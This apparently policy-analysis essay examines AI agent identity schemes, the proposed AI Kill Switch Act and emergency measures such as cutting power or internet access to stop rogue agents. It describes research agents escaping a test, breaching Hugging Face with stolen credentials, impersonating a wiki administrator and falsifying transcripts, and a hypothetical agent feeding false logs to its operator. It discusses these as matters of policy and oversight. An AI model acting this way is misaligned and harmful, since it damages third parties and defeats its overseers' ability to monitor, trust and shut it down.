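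Adler and colleagues favour having many issuers because it would spread the power. But it would also weaken the limit on credentials per person and make a careless issuer more likely. Sites would then have to decide which issuers to trust, and they might again leave the choice to a large company. The blog calls for debate about these rules now, at the IETF, before anyone deploys the scheme.

Sada argues that AI can fake any signal that starts out digital, including identity documents and selfies, which would leave few alternatives to checking people in person. His company, Tools for Humanity, does those checks, so it benefits if sites accept his argument. Its co-founder Sam Altman also heads OpenAI, so he stands to gain both from agents and from a way to tell people apart from them. Sada may still be right, but a site would be wise to look for support from someone who doesn't sell in-person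 checks.

### What happens to anonymity

Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what identifying agents would mean for the people they act for. She had just attended an IETF meeting in San Francisco where several groups discussed agents' identity, focusing mostly on the agents themselves. But a personal agent may work for one person all day. If it used the same name and key everywhere, sites could combine their records and learn what that person reads, where they bank and which illnesses they look up. A signature covering the operator's whole service would reveal much less, because it would not distinguish that person from the service's many other users.

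Trusted Agent Delegation aims to keep identification in proportion to risk, so a site that only shows articles could ask for nothing about the user. Cloudflare also supports a protocol called MOLE, which would let a site limit the number of requests without identifying users, and PACT could show that a person was present without naming them. These tools would protect privacy if sites chose to use them.

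However, sites have reasons to ask for more than they need. A persistent identifier helps them advertise and catch people who share subscriptions, while visitors bear most of the loss of privacy. Biometric Update describes the levels as something websites can require according to risk, but the sites themselves judge the risk. A government could limit what sites may demand, just as privacy laws in many countries restrict the collection of personal data. Without such limits, the unique level could spread from banks to places where people have good reasons to be anonymous, such as a forum for victims of abuse.

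### The July breach with these credentials in place

None of these schemes would have kept OpenAI's agents inside their test environment. They also do little to stop an agent from reading public pages, since a site like the bug tracker those agents opened first has no reason to require credentials from readers.

The agents that breached Hugging Face used stolen credentials. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* cites the breach as a warning about agents that pass for human users. If Hugging Face had tied each access token to a private key on its owner's computer, the tokens the agents found would have been useless without that key. But every customer whose programs upload or download models would have had to set up keys, and someone careless enough to publish a token might publish a key as well. The agents also exploited flaws in Hugging Face's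 software, which better credentials would not have fixed.

Proof of personhood would not have helped at this point, because the exposed credentials belonged to users who could already have proved they were human.

Signed requests might have revealed sooner whose agents were responsible. If OpenAI's network had automatically signed everything that left its research computers, Hugging Face would have seen OpenAI's name on 11 July, when the agents first got in, and could have called the company nine days before OpenAI worked out that the agents were its own. But OpenAI believed these agents had no way to reach the internet, so it had no reason to set up signatures for them. The agents had also taken control of machines on OpenAI's network and could perhaps have removed the signatures.

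OpenAI's name might even have helped the agents, because a site that trusted the company for its well-behaved commercial products could have given the company's experimental model the same access. The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity industry group, describes a similar problem called "identity drift", in which an agent's abilities change but others' trust in it stays the same. To avoid this, OpenAI would have to use separate keys for its research models, and sites would have to treat those keys differently.

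Proof of personhood could have helped more with the German-language wiki where OpenAI's agents posed as the administrator. If the wiki had required a personhood credential from each new user, an agent would have needed a stolen or borrowed one to open the account. But the wiki's volunteer writers would all have needed credentials too, and some might have stopped contributing.

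## The AI Kill Switch Act and orders to switch models off

US Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat, California) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI said that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their models. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue a shutdown order, a legal command to shut models down.

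The sponsors present the bill as an answer to the breach, but the draft on Lieu's website is date-stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. This may explain why the bill fits the breach less well than its sponsors suggest.

### Which companies and models the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers an AI system if the computing power needed to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company has duties under the bill if it runs such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

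Read literally, the revenue test might leave a developer with no duties towards a model released this year until next year, because the model earned nothing last year, even though the newest models are often the most capable. The drafters may have meant the revenue from all of a company's large models. The Secretary could settle the question, because the bill requires these definitions to be updated within 90 days of becoming law and every year after that. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the job would fall to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security.

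A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from producing any output, cut off its users, suspend a single account or pattern of use that looks dangerous, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model down, giving it less computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that rely on it to an earlier version. If a model's browsing agent were breaking into websites, for example, the company could turn off browsing and leave translation running.

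### When the Secretary could give an order

The Secretary could give an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, and would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Four kinds of event count:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
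- The model does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by getting access to its own weights without permission. The bill calls this a loss-of-control scenario.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing".

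The definition of a loss-of-control scenario is very broad because it includes no minimum level of harm. A customer service agent that learned to seek good ratings instead of solving problems would arguably be pursuing an unintended goal. The requirement that any order be proportionate to the incident protects its developer from a shutdown.

The incident must also have happened before the government can give orders. A credible risk of catastrophe is not enough, although one supporter, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, says in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) that the government could act when a model poses one. The bill mentions credible risk only where it describes the abilities that companies must maintain.

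A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. The department checks this, inspecting the site if necessary, and reports to Congress. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. No judge has to approve an order in advance, and the bill sets no expiry date for orders.

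The Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million for each day it breaks the law, or up to $20 million a day if it defies an emergency order. A company that barely meets the revenue test takes in about $1.4 million a day from its models, so the higher fine would be more than 14 times that. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day and could afford to pay the fine while it fought the order in court.

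### The sponsors' case, and the order to Anthropic

The sponsors mainly argue that no law now requires developers of powerful models to be able to shut those models down. Lieu says such systems can "even resist human intervention", and that the government needs clear authority and a clear process for shutting them down. His office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut models down. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who also supports the bill, compares it to brakes, which let a car go faster. He expects developers who can stop their agents to release products sooner and win customers from those who can't. If he is right, companies already have a commercial reason to build a good switch, so a legal requirement is less necessary.

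There is better evidence for the need for a clear process. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access by all foreign nationals to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes that the government did not publish the order and that, according to Anthropic, it cited national security authorities. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying. The department withdrew the restrictions in a letter dated 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had added safeguards, according to Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos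 and Fable models*.

This is the closest thing to a real shutdown order so far. It shows that a developer can already switch off a model running on computers it controls, that the government can already make the developer do so, and that an order aimed at some users can affect all of them. Anthropic objected less to the power than to how the government used it. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), the company says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

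Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problem behind the June order, which it describes as the models' advanced hacking capabilities. But a dangerous capability isn't a covered incident under the bill, so the Secretary could have used it to give that order only if one of the models had also misbehaved in one of the four ways. The bill also doesn't stop the Commerce Department from using export law again.

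### The July breach, day by day

The sponsors' other example is the breach of Hugging Face. Suppose the bill had been law in July 2026, with its rules in place, and the breach had counted as a covered incident.

| July 2026 | What was happening | What an order could have done |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | OpenAI's agents reach the internet and find exposed passwords | Nothing, because the department has no report of an incident |
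| 11–13 | The agents are inside Hugging Face, which cuts them off on 13 July | Nothing, because Hugging Face doesn't know whose agents they are |
| 14–18 | The agents attack OpenAI's own computers, and Hugging Face announces the break-in | Nothing, because nobody knows which company to order |
| 19–20 | OpenAI receives an alert, begins ending the runs within hours and concludes that its agents were responsible | Very little, because OpenAI is already acting |
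| 21–23 | OpenAI tells the public and finishes shutting down its work with the research models | Perhaps bring the full shutdown forward by a day or two |
| 24–29 | One more version of the research model is still in use | An inspection might find it sooner |

The attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week when OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so no order could have prevented it. The agents spread across Hugging Face's servers within hours. Even if Hugging Face had identified OpenAI on 11 July, the Secretary would have had to establish the facts and consult two other officials before issuing an order. Calling OpenAI would probably have been quicker. An order is most useful against a developer that knows its model is causing harm and refuses to stop it, and OpenAI did not refuse.

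The order's other requirements would have been more useful than the shutdown. OpenAI would have had to preserve its records, and government inspectors could have checked that it had stopped using the models. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's response to the alert on 19 July.

The bill's reporting rule might have helped earlier. A company has to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. OpenAI staff noticed some of the agents' forbidden internet access in late May, so a report would have been due by about mid-June, weeks before the breach. A security tool detected scanning on 27 June, and a report on that would have been due by 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. But the staff on call in June saw no need to stop the test and might not have recognised the activity as something to report.

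All of this assumes that the bill would cover the breach, which is doubtful. Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) points out that the breach began in an internal test and involved a model OpenAI hadn't released. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that a company offers to others.

Government lawyers could answer that the test did not extend to Hugging Face's servers, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and another company's live servers are not one. They could also point out that OpenAI sells one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol. The sponsors' press release names only this model, although the unreleased research model was far more active.

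Congress could remove much of this doubt by limiting the exclusion to tests whose effects stay inside the test environment and by covering models that a company uses only internally. Without these changes, OpenAI could argue that the law did not apply to the incident the bill's sponsors cite most often.

### Who should hold the switch

In September Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require any advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, but the company would decide when to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks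 first. Kennedy rejected this as a further delay. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* reports that Kennedy called his own bill imperfect but necessary.

Leaving the decision to the company has practical advantages, because its engineers know the system and can act within hours. But they may misjudge a warning, as OpenAI's did in June, and the company has a reason to wait if switching off its main product would lose it a great deal of money. Under the House bill, a company could still act alone, and the government could compel it to act if it didn't.

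Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worries more about the government. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he calls a mandatory switch for any information technology "extraordinarily dangerous" if someone abuses it, and raises concerns about free speech. The article also describes a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" in national emergencies, which its supporters abandoned partly because critics feared giving the government so much control over the internet.

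Shutting down an AI model is a narrower measure than shutting down the whole internet, but millions of people may use the model to read and write. Under the House bill, an administration that disliked a company could call minor misbehaviour a loss-of-control scenario and order a shutdown. The company's first appeal would go to the official who gave the order. The report to Congress and the court review would discourage this, though both come after the shutdown. A better safeguard would be for every order to expire after a few days unless a judge extended it. The government could still act quickly in an emergency.

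The government would also need people who understand the systems. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants Congress to examine whether CISA has enough staff and money for the work it already does. An agency short of experts would depend on the developer to explain what had gone wrong and which measures would be proportionate.

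The agents themselves could also disable the switch, a difficulty that IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* mentions. In July OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to some of the company's research computers, so a switch running on such machines would be unreliable. The House bill treats interference with a shutdown as grounds for an order, but another order is of little use if the company can no longer carry it out. A government might then have to cut the electricity or the network connection.

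### Services that depend on the model

Paul also asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the software that analyses prescriptions. Under the House bill they almost certainly wouldn't, because few medical practices earn $500 million from an AI model. But a pharmacy that used a covered model to check for dangerous drug combinations could lose those checks without warning, since the developer only has to notify users as soon as practicable.

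The bill's drafters anticipated some of this. When writing the rules, the Secretary has to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the possibility of moving services to a backup or an earlier version. An earlier version would keep the pharmacy's checks running if it did not have the same fault. But the Secretary only has to consider these measures, so the rules might not require them. Rules that required a tested backup for essential services would be a stronger answer to Paul, although keeping an older model ready to run costs money.

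Milder orders reduce the harm too. If a few accounts are causing the trouble, the company can suspend only those accounts, provided it can tell them apart from the rest. Anthropic's response to the June order suggests that sorting users by nationality, at least, was too hard to do quickly.

### A minimum that companies stop at

Thierer also thinks a legal standard could make companies less careful. He warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies do what the government requires and no longer compete to do better.

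This objection is stronger against detailed rules about how safe a model must be than against a rule that its developer must be able to stop it, because a company without a working switch has not exceeded any baseline. But some switches are much better than others. After OpenAI reported that it had shut down its research models, it found one more still in use. If the law required only that a company have a switch, the company might never practise using it or keep a list of every running copy. The bill leaves such details to the Secretary, so Thierer's worry applies mostly to rules that nobody has written yet. Regular drills with an inspector present would make it harder to comply only on paper.

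He also fears that the bill would put American companies at a disadvantage, because American law doesn't govern Chinese systems. The bill's definition of a covered company isn't limited to American ones, but it would be hard to collect a fine from a company with no American assets. Maintaining a switch would probably cost American developers little. A long shutdown could cost them far more, because customers who lost a model for 18 days might move to a foreign one.

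### Copies that the developer cannot reach

A company can switch off only the models it controls, so a shutdown order cannot stop copies of a published model that other people run. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security, which helps companies keep track of their agents, told IT Brew that a universal switch is almost impossible today because people can choose from so many models and agents. He compared it to shutting down the whole internet.

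The House bill covers only companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar, so a developer that only publishes a model's files would probably have no duties. A cloud company that ran a published model for paying customers might have duties if the model was expensive enough to develop and earned the company $500 million a year. An order could then stop that company's copies, but not a copy running on a criminal's own computers. The Secretary must consider how developers release their weights when updating the definitions, but extending the law to published models would not make it possible to switch off copies that people had already downloaded.

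In an August CNBC interview reprinted by his office (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu said the bill was urgent because advanced closed-weight models, whose files their developers keep private, were already hacking other companies. That was true of the July breach. But the argument weakens as published models catch up, which OpenAI expects to happen soon. Rebholz's alternative is for organisations to control their own agents and defend themselves against everyone else's. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular suggests giving agents credentials that expire after a set time. An agent whose credential had expired could no longer use the service that issued it, whoever had built the model.

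### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Neither bill had become law by early December. The House bill, H.R. 9917, was with the Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast. The committee has been promoting four other AI bills. One of these, described in ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, would help federal agencies find the AI agents on their networks and switch them off if necessary. In the Senate, Paul's objection means Kennedy's bill would have to go through the ordinary procedure instead of a faster one.

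Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Otherwise the bill will lapse and he will have to reintroduce it. His position will be stronger then, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moran will help lead a new bipartisan group of House members concerned with AI safety.

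Lieu's bill will also compete with other proposals. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, proposes requiring AI companies to have a federal charter and letting federal inspectors order emergency shutdowns, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Because that power covers development, it could apply to an unreleased model like the one that did most of the damage in July. It would also let the government act before a disaster, though officials might have struggled to show, before the agents broke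 out, that a test of hacking skills posed a catastrophic risk.

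## Cutting off electricity or the internet itself

A shutdown order works only if somebody can carry it out. If a developer has lost control of an agent's model, or the model runs on someone else's computers, a government might try to cut off electricity or internet access to the computers running it. This would hurt many people who have nothing to do with the agent, so officials would consider it only if the agent was doing great damage and easier measures had failed.

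### Dario Amodei's warning

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described damage on that scale in an essay calling for slower AI development, as Berkowitz reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (2026) on 12 September. Amodei started from the breach of Hugging Face. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes him describing OpenAI's agents as "a fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thought a more capable swarm that was just as badly aligned could have caused a catastrophe.

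He worried that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), such a swarm might be "capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a warning also quoted in NDTV's *AI Swarm Could Take Over Internet In 6 To 12 Months*. He did not predict that a swarm would do this. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected it to grow if AI became more powerful without better safeguards.

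A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that follow someone else's commands, and these computers don't need to run the AI model that directs them. In July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers while the model stayed on OpenAI's machines. A much larger botnet could work the same way, with a model in a few data centres directing millions of ordinary devices. Switching off the model would stop it from sending new commands, but the programs on the hijacked devices might keep following their last instructions.

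### Agents that pay for their own computers

Switching off the model would be harder if it ran on computers it had obtained for itself. Dawn Song, an AI safety researcher, and her co-authors call such agents self-sovereign. They say a self-sovereign agent would need to decide for itself what to do, obtain and pay for computing power and other resources, and be able to move its weights and the software that runs them between hosting companies. It would also need to change its behaviour and make new tools as its circumstances change. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not copy their weights or look for replacement computers, so they were not self-sovereign.

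Money limits how far such agents could spread. A large AI model needs expensive chips, electricity and cooling for as long as it runs, so somebody has to pay for every additional copy. A computer worm, by contrast, can infect a million machines at no extra cost to its author.

As an invented example, suppose a capable model needs a machine with eight AI chips, and a cloud company rents out the chips for $2 each per hour. The machine costs $384 a day. If it can run 20 agents at once, each agent has to bring in about $19 a day to cover the rent. A swarm of 700 agents, roughly the number that joined the attack on Hugging Face, would need 35 machines, which would cost about $4.9 million a year.

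An agent might well earn $19 a day from small online jobs if it had no competitors. But if thousands of agents offered the same work, the price would fall, perhaps until it barely covered their costs. Agents could make more money from crime, such as stealing or blackmailing people with secrets found in leaked data. They could also avoid paying for computing by breaking into machines with suitable chips, but those chips are expensive, so their owners would have good reason to watch for unauthorized use.

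These costs limit how many self-sovereign agents could exist, but would not prevent a few from existing. More could exist if chips became cheaper or smaller models became more capable. For now, the agents' need to pay gives people a way to intervene without cutting off a city's electricity. A cloud company can end a rental, and a bank can freeze an account.

### Why some computer scientists doubt the warning

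Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, thinks the internet's structure protects it from a takeover. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, he describes it as a network of networks, where billions of devices connect through routers that come from different manufacturers and run different operating systems. An attacker who finds a flaw in one manufacturer's routers can't use it on all the others. "There is no central switch to flip", Misra says, and the internet's designers built it to survive the loss of any part.

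This variety is a good defence when skilled people have to spend weeks looking for a flaw in each product, but a weaker one against agents that can search many products at the same time. When OpenAI told its agents to attack its new training environment, they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had outside connections. Many products also share software, such as the Linux kernel, so one flaw can affect devices that otherwise have little in common. Variety would probably slow a swarm a great deal, but Misra doesn't show that it would stop one.

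John Thickstun of Cornell University says a takeover would require enormous computing power. The advanced chips that provide it are scarce, governments restrict their export, and agents would need human help to get many more. Kevin Hamlen, who directs a cybersecurity institute at the University of Texas at Dallas, thinks the same shortage limits criminals. He told CBS News the danger will come when they have enough dedicated computing resources for long enough.

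The shortage of chips is a strong objection to the idea that a model could copy itself all over the internet. It is a weaker objection to the botnet Amodei described, because most machines in a botnet need no special chips. The agents would still need enough computing power to find security flaws and manage the machines they had hijacked, and nobody knows how much that would be.

Several of the other experts worry about smaller disruptions. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that "it doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, also doubts that agents could paralyse the internet, but thinks they could cut connections in one region by hacking a power station or using an authorised person's credentials to shut it down. On this evidence, a takeover of the entire internet by September 2027 looks unlikely, but a regional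 emergency or an attack on hundreds of organisations at once is plausible enough for governments to plan for.

### An agent in a rented data centre

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) consider an emergency of this smaller kind in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper that Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab released on 28 October. They ask whether US authorities could cut off the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control, and conclude that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law.

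The case for cutting the power applies when a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware that people can identify and no developer can shut down the software. It doesn't rest on a threat to civilisation, because officials might simply disregard legal obstacles in that situation. It also doesn't cover situations in which the company responsible can stop the agent.

In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model and trains it further for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs its agent in a colocation data centre, a building where many companies rent space for their servers. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It demands payments, which it describes as consulting fees, and creates new credentials for itself, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It also gives the firm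 false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The developer doesn't control the firm's version of the agent or the servers it runs on, so ordering the developer to shut it down would achieve nothing.

Colgan and colleagues set out six possible responses, in order of escalation:

| Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor the agent | The developer or the company using the model | The agent hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
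| Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The agent has credentials that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Force others to disconnect it from the network | Companies that carry internet traffic or connect networks | One connection stays open, or the law proves unsuitable |
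| Cut off grid electricity | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Cutting the power is the last resort because it is the least precise and most damaging response. It becomes relevant if the developer can't or won't act, if the agent has compromised the developer's controls, or if people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable agent could cause any of these failures by deceiving or threatening the people in charge.

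The July breach makes some of this easier to believe, since OpenAI's agents experimented with falsifying their transcripts. But people can also fail to act without being deceived, as OpenAI's staff did when they let the test continue in June.

RAND, an American research organisation, has had people practise this kind of decision. In four runs of an exercise described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), participants acted as the US president's senior national security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for the country and recommend a response. Exercises like this could help officials spend less time arguing over whether to act, but the officials would still need a measure that worked.

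### Finding the agent and overcoming its backup power

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty finding the agent, backup power at the site, and uncertainty about the law and the institutions involved.

Finding the agent is hard because running a model takes much less computing power than training it. The places that could run a dangerous model are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than the places that could have trained it. The model may also be running in several of them at once. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that very powerful AI systems run across multiple computers, so there is "no single plug to pull".

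In July, even a government with full control of the electricity grid would not have known which building to disconnect until OpenAI traced the attack to its own computers.

Even when officials know which building to cut off, it may keep running without the grid. Data centres have batteries and generators so that a power cut doesn't interrupt their customers' work. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

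Data centres in Virginia, which has more of them than anywhere else in the world, have dropped off the grid several times. *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, by the blogger alchristie, reprints a Wall Street Journal report on two of these events. In July 2024 about 70 data centres left the grid when a high-voltage line failed, and in February 2025 roughly 40 switched to backup power after a fault on another line. pv magazine's *Flexing their intelligence* (2026) describes a larger event in July 2026, when a fault in Ashburn made data centres switch to emergency power and the load on the grid fell by more than 3 gigawatts almost instantly. The data centres' equipment switched over automatically, and it would probably do much the same if a utility cut them off deliberately.

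*US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026) reports that in July the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to run on their backup generators so that households could have more electricity for air conditioning. The department could do this because data centres can keep working without the grid.

Some data centers hardly need the grid. Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI agreed to remove 69 temporary gas turbines that power its Mississippi facility, but will keep 41 permanent ones. To stop an agent at such a site, officials might have to cut off the gas supply as well as the grid power. At other sites, they could stop deliveries of generator fuel, but the agent could keep working until the tanks were empty.

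Cutting off many data centres at once could also damage the grid. Electricity supply has to match demand from moment to moment, so when a large user suddenly disconnects, grid operators have to reduce supply just as quickly. In the events of 2024 and 2025, the loss was less than 2,000 megawatts, and the operator, PJM, coped. Mike Bryson, a senior vice president at PJM, asked what would happen if the loss were 3,000 or 5,000 megawatts. The loss in the Ashburn event has since exceeded 3,000 megawatts.

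This makes the cut-off least suitable when officials don't know where the agent is. Disconnecting one rented data centre would probably cause the grid little trouble, but disconnecting every data centre in northern Virginia to be sure of reaching the agent could black out homes and hospitals while the agent kept running on backup power.

### Why the realistic route runs through the courts

The law is the other main obstacle. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that the people who wrote the power grid's rules did not foresee that anyone might need to disconnect an industrial site urgently. They also did not expect that events in a computing facility could harm people thousands of miles away and require an immediate response.

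Colgan and colleagues call cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop". They think the realistic way to stop the agent, if the companies involved won't act voluntarily, is through the courts. If the data centre's operator simply refused to shut down the agent's servers, a court could order it to.

This has practical advantages over an order to the electricity company. The operator can shut off the backup generators as well as the grid connection, and it can usually switch off one customer's servers and leave the rest running. In the example of the rented data centre, a hospital might keep its records in the same building as the agent. An electricity company can cut off only the whole building, and the hospital's servers might lose power too once the generators ran out of fuel.

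The disadvantage is delay. Heatmap warns that an agent might copy itself elsewhere before officials could get and carry out a court order. A judge can issue a temporary order quickly in an emergency, but somebody first has to find the agent, gather evidence and persuade the judge that the danger is real.

How much the delay matters depends on what the agent can do with the time. The agent in the rented data centre has already been active for weeks, so another two days might add little to the damage. But if it can move its weights to a different hosting company in an hour, two days is far too long. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

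Colgan and colleagues criticise current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it, though they don't propose a new law. The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses this criticism because it would require developers to maintain a working way to shut down their models. However, it places no duties on data centres that only rent out space. A modest addition would require large data centres to keep someone on call who could isolate a customer's servers within minutes of a valid order. This would cost much less than rebuilding the electricity grid to handle a rare emergency, but it wouldn't cover data centres in other countries.

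### The president's emergency powers over networks

Officials could also disconnect the data centre from the internet but leave its electricity on. The agent would keep running, but it could no longer attack anyone outside the building or send out copies of itself.

The main US law on this is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. It allows the president to close radio stations or put them under government control after proclaiming a national emergency, if national security or defence requires it. The president may close or take over wire facilities only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war involving the United States. Congress wrote these powers long before the internet, but the Act defines wire communication as sending writing, pictures and sounds by cable, so government lawyers could argue that this definition covers internet traffic.

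This law is a poor fit for an agent that nobody controls, which might cause a national emergency without any country threatening war. The president could then arguably close mobile phone masts, which transmit by radio, but not the cables that connect data centres to the internet. The government would have a stronger case if a hostile state had released the agent, but establishing that could take longer than the attack.

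Colgan and colleagues describe the legal powers for forcing a network disconnection as "ill-suited, untested, or both". They also see a practical difficulty, because a data centre may be connected through several companies that carry internet traffic and several exchanges where networks meet. Officials would have to reach all of them, and a single missed connection might keep the agent online.

### Three measures against an agent that has spread worldwide

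US courts and the US president can't do much about servers in other countries. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates emergencies in which people could regain control of an AI at extreme cost from those in which they could not regain it. For the second kind, it recommends investing immediately in resilience to reduce the number of ways an AI could attack.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, November 2025) examines what a government might do about a rogue AI that has spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe for people or governments. In this scenario, the drawbacks of a response are no longer a reason to reject it. The paper considers three extreme measures that a government could, in principle, take alone and at short notice.

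One measure is to explode a nuclear weapon far above the ground, creating a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power systems over a huge area. The pulse would damage hospitals' equipment as readily as the agent's. Another nuclear power might also mistake the explosion for the start of a war, so this measure could cause a worse disaster than the one it was supposed to end.

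Another option is to deploy specialised AI tools that might hunt for the rogue AI's copies or compete with them for computing power. These tools would do less physical damage than a nuclear explosion. But to reach the copies, they might have to enter computers around the world without the owners' permission, which is what made the rogue AI dangerous. Their makers would also need to be sure they could control these tools after failing to control the rogue AI.

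The remaining measure is a shutdown of the internet worldwide. Vermeer expects that this would be very disruptive and unlikely to be fully effective.

It isn't obvious who could shut down the whole internet, because it consists of tens of thousands of independently run networks and no office has authority over all of them. A government can order the networks on its own territory to disconnect. Egypt's government did this in January 2011, and most of the country went offline for about five days. The shutdown was quick because a few large providers carried most of the traffic, but one smaller provider still stayed online several days longer than the rest. A worldwide shutdown would need similar orders from nearly every government, including rivals that might suspect the emergency was a trick.

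A successful shutdown would not delete the agents either. Each copy could keep running in its own data centre, and hijacked devices would still hold the programs that made them part of the botnet. Engineers would have to clean these machines before reconnecting them. The shutdown would give them some time to do this, but it would also make the work harder, because they normally use the internet to compare findings and distribute repairs. If they missed some machines, the agents could start spreading again when the networks came back.

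The world produces about $300 billion worth of goods and services a day. If a shutdown stopped only one-fifth of that, it would cost $60 billion a day, or $300 billion after five days. The one-fifth is an assumption, since nobody knows how much work could continue offline. On that assumption, a shutdown might within a week do as much economic damage as the hundreds of billions of dollars that Amodei feared from a takeover. It would make sense only if the agents were about to do something much worse, such as disabling power stations across several countries.

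### What the lack of a central switch means for a shutdown

Misra's argument that the internet has no central switch applies to governments as well as agents. Anyone trying to take over or shut down the whole internet would have to deal with thousands of separate networks, which is a good reason to doubt that either would happen completely.

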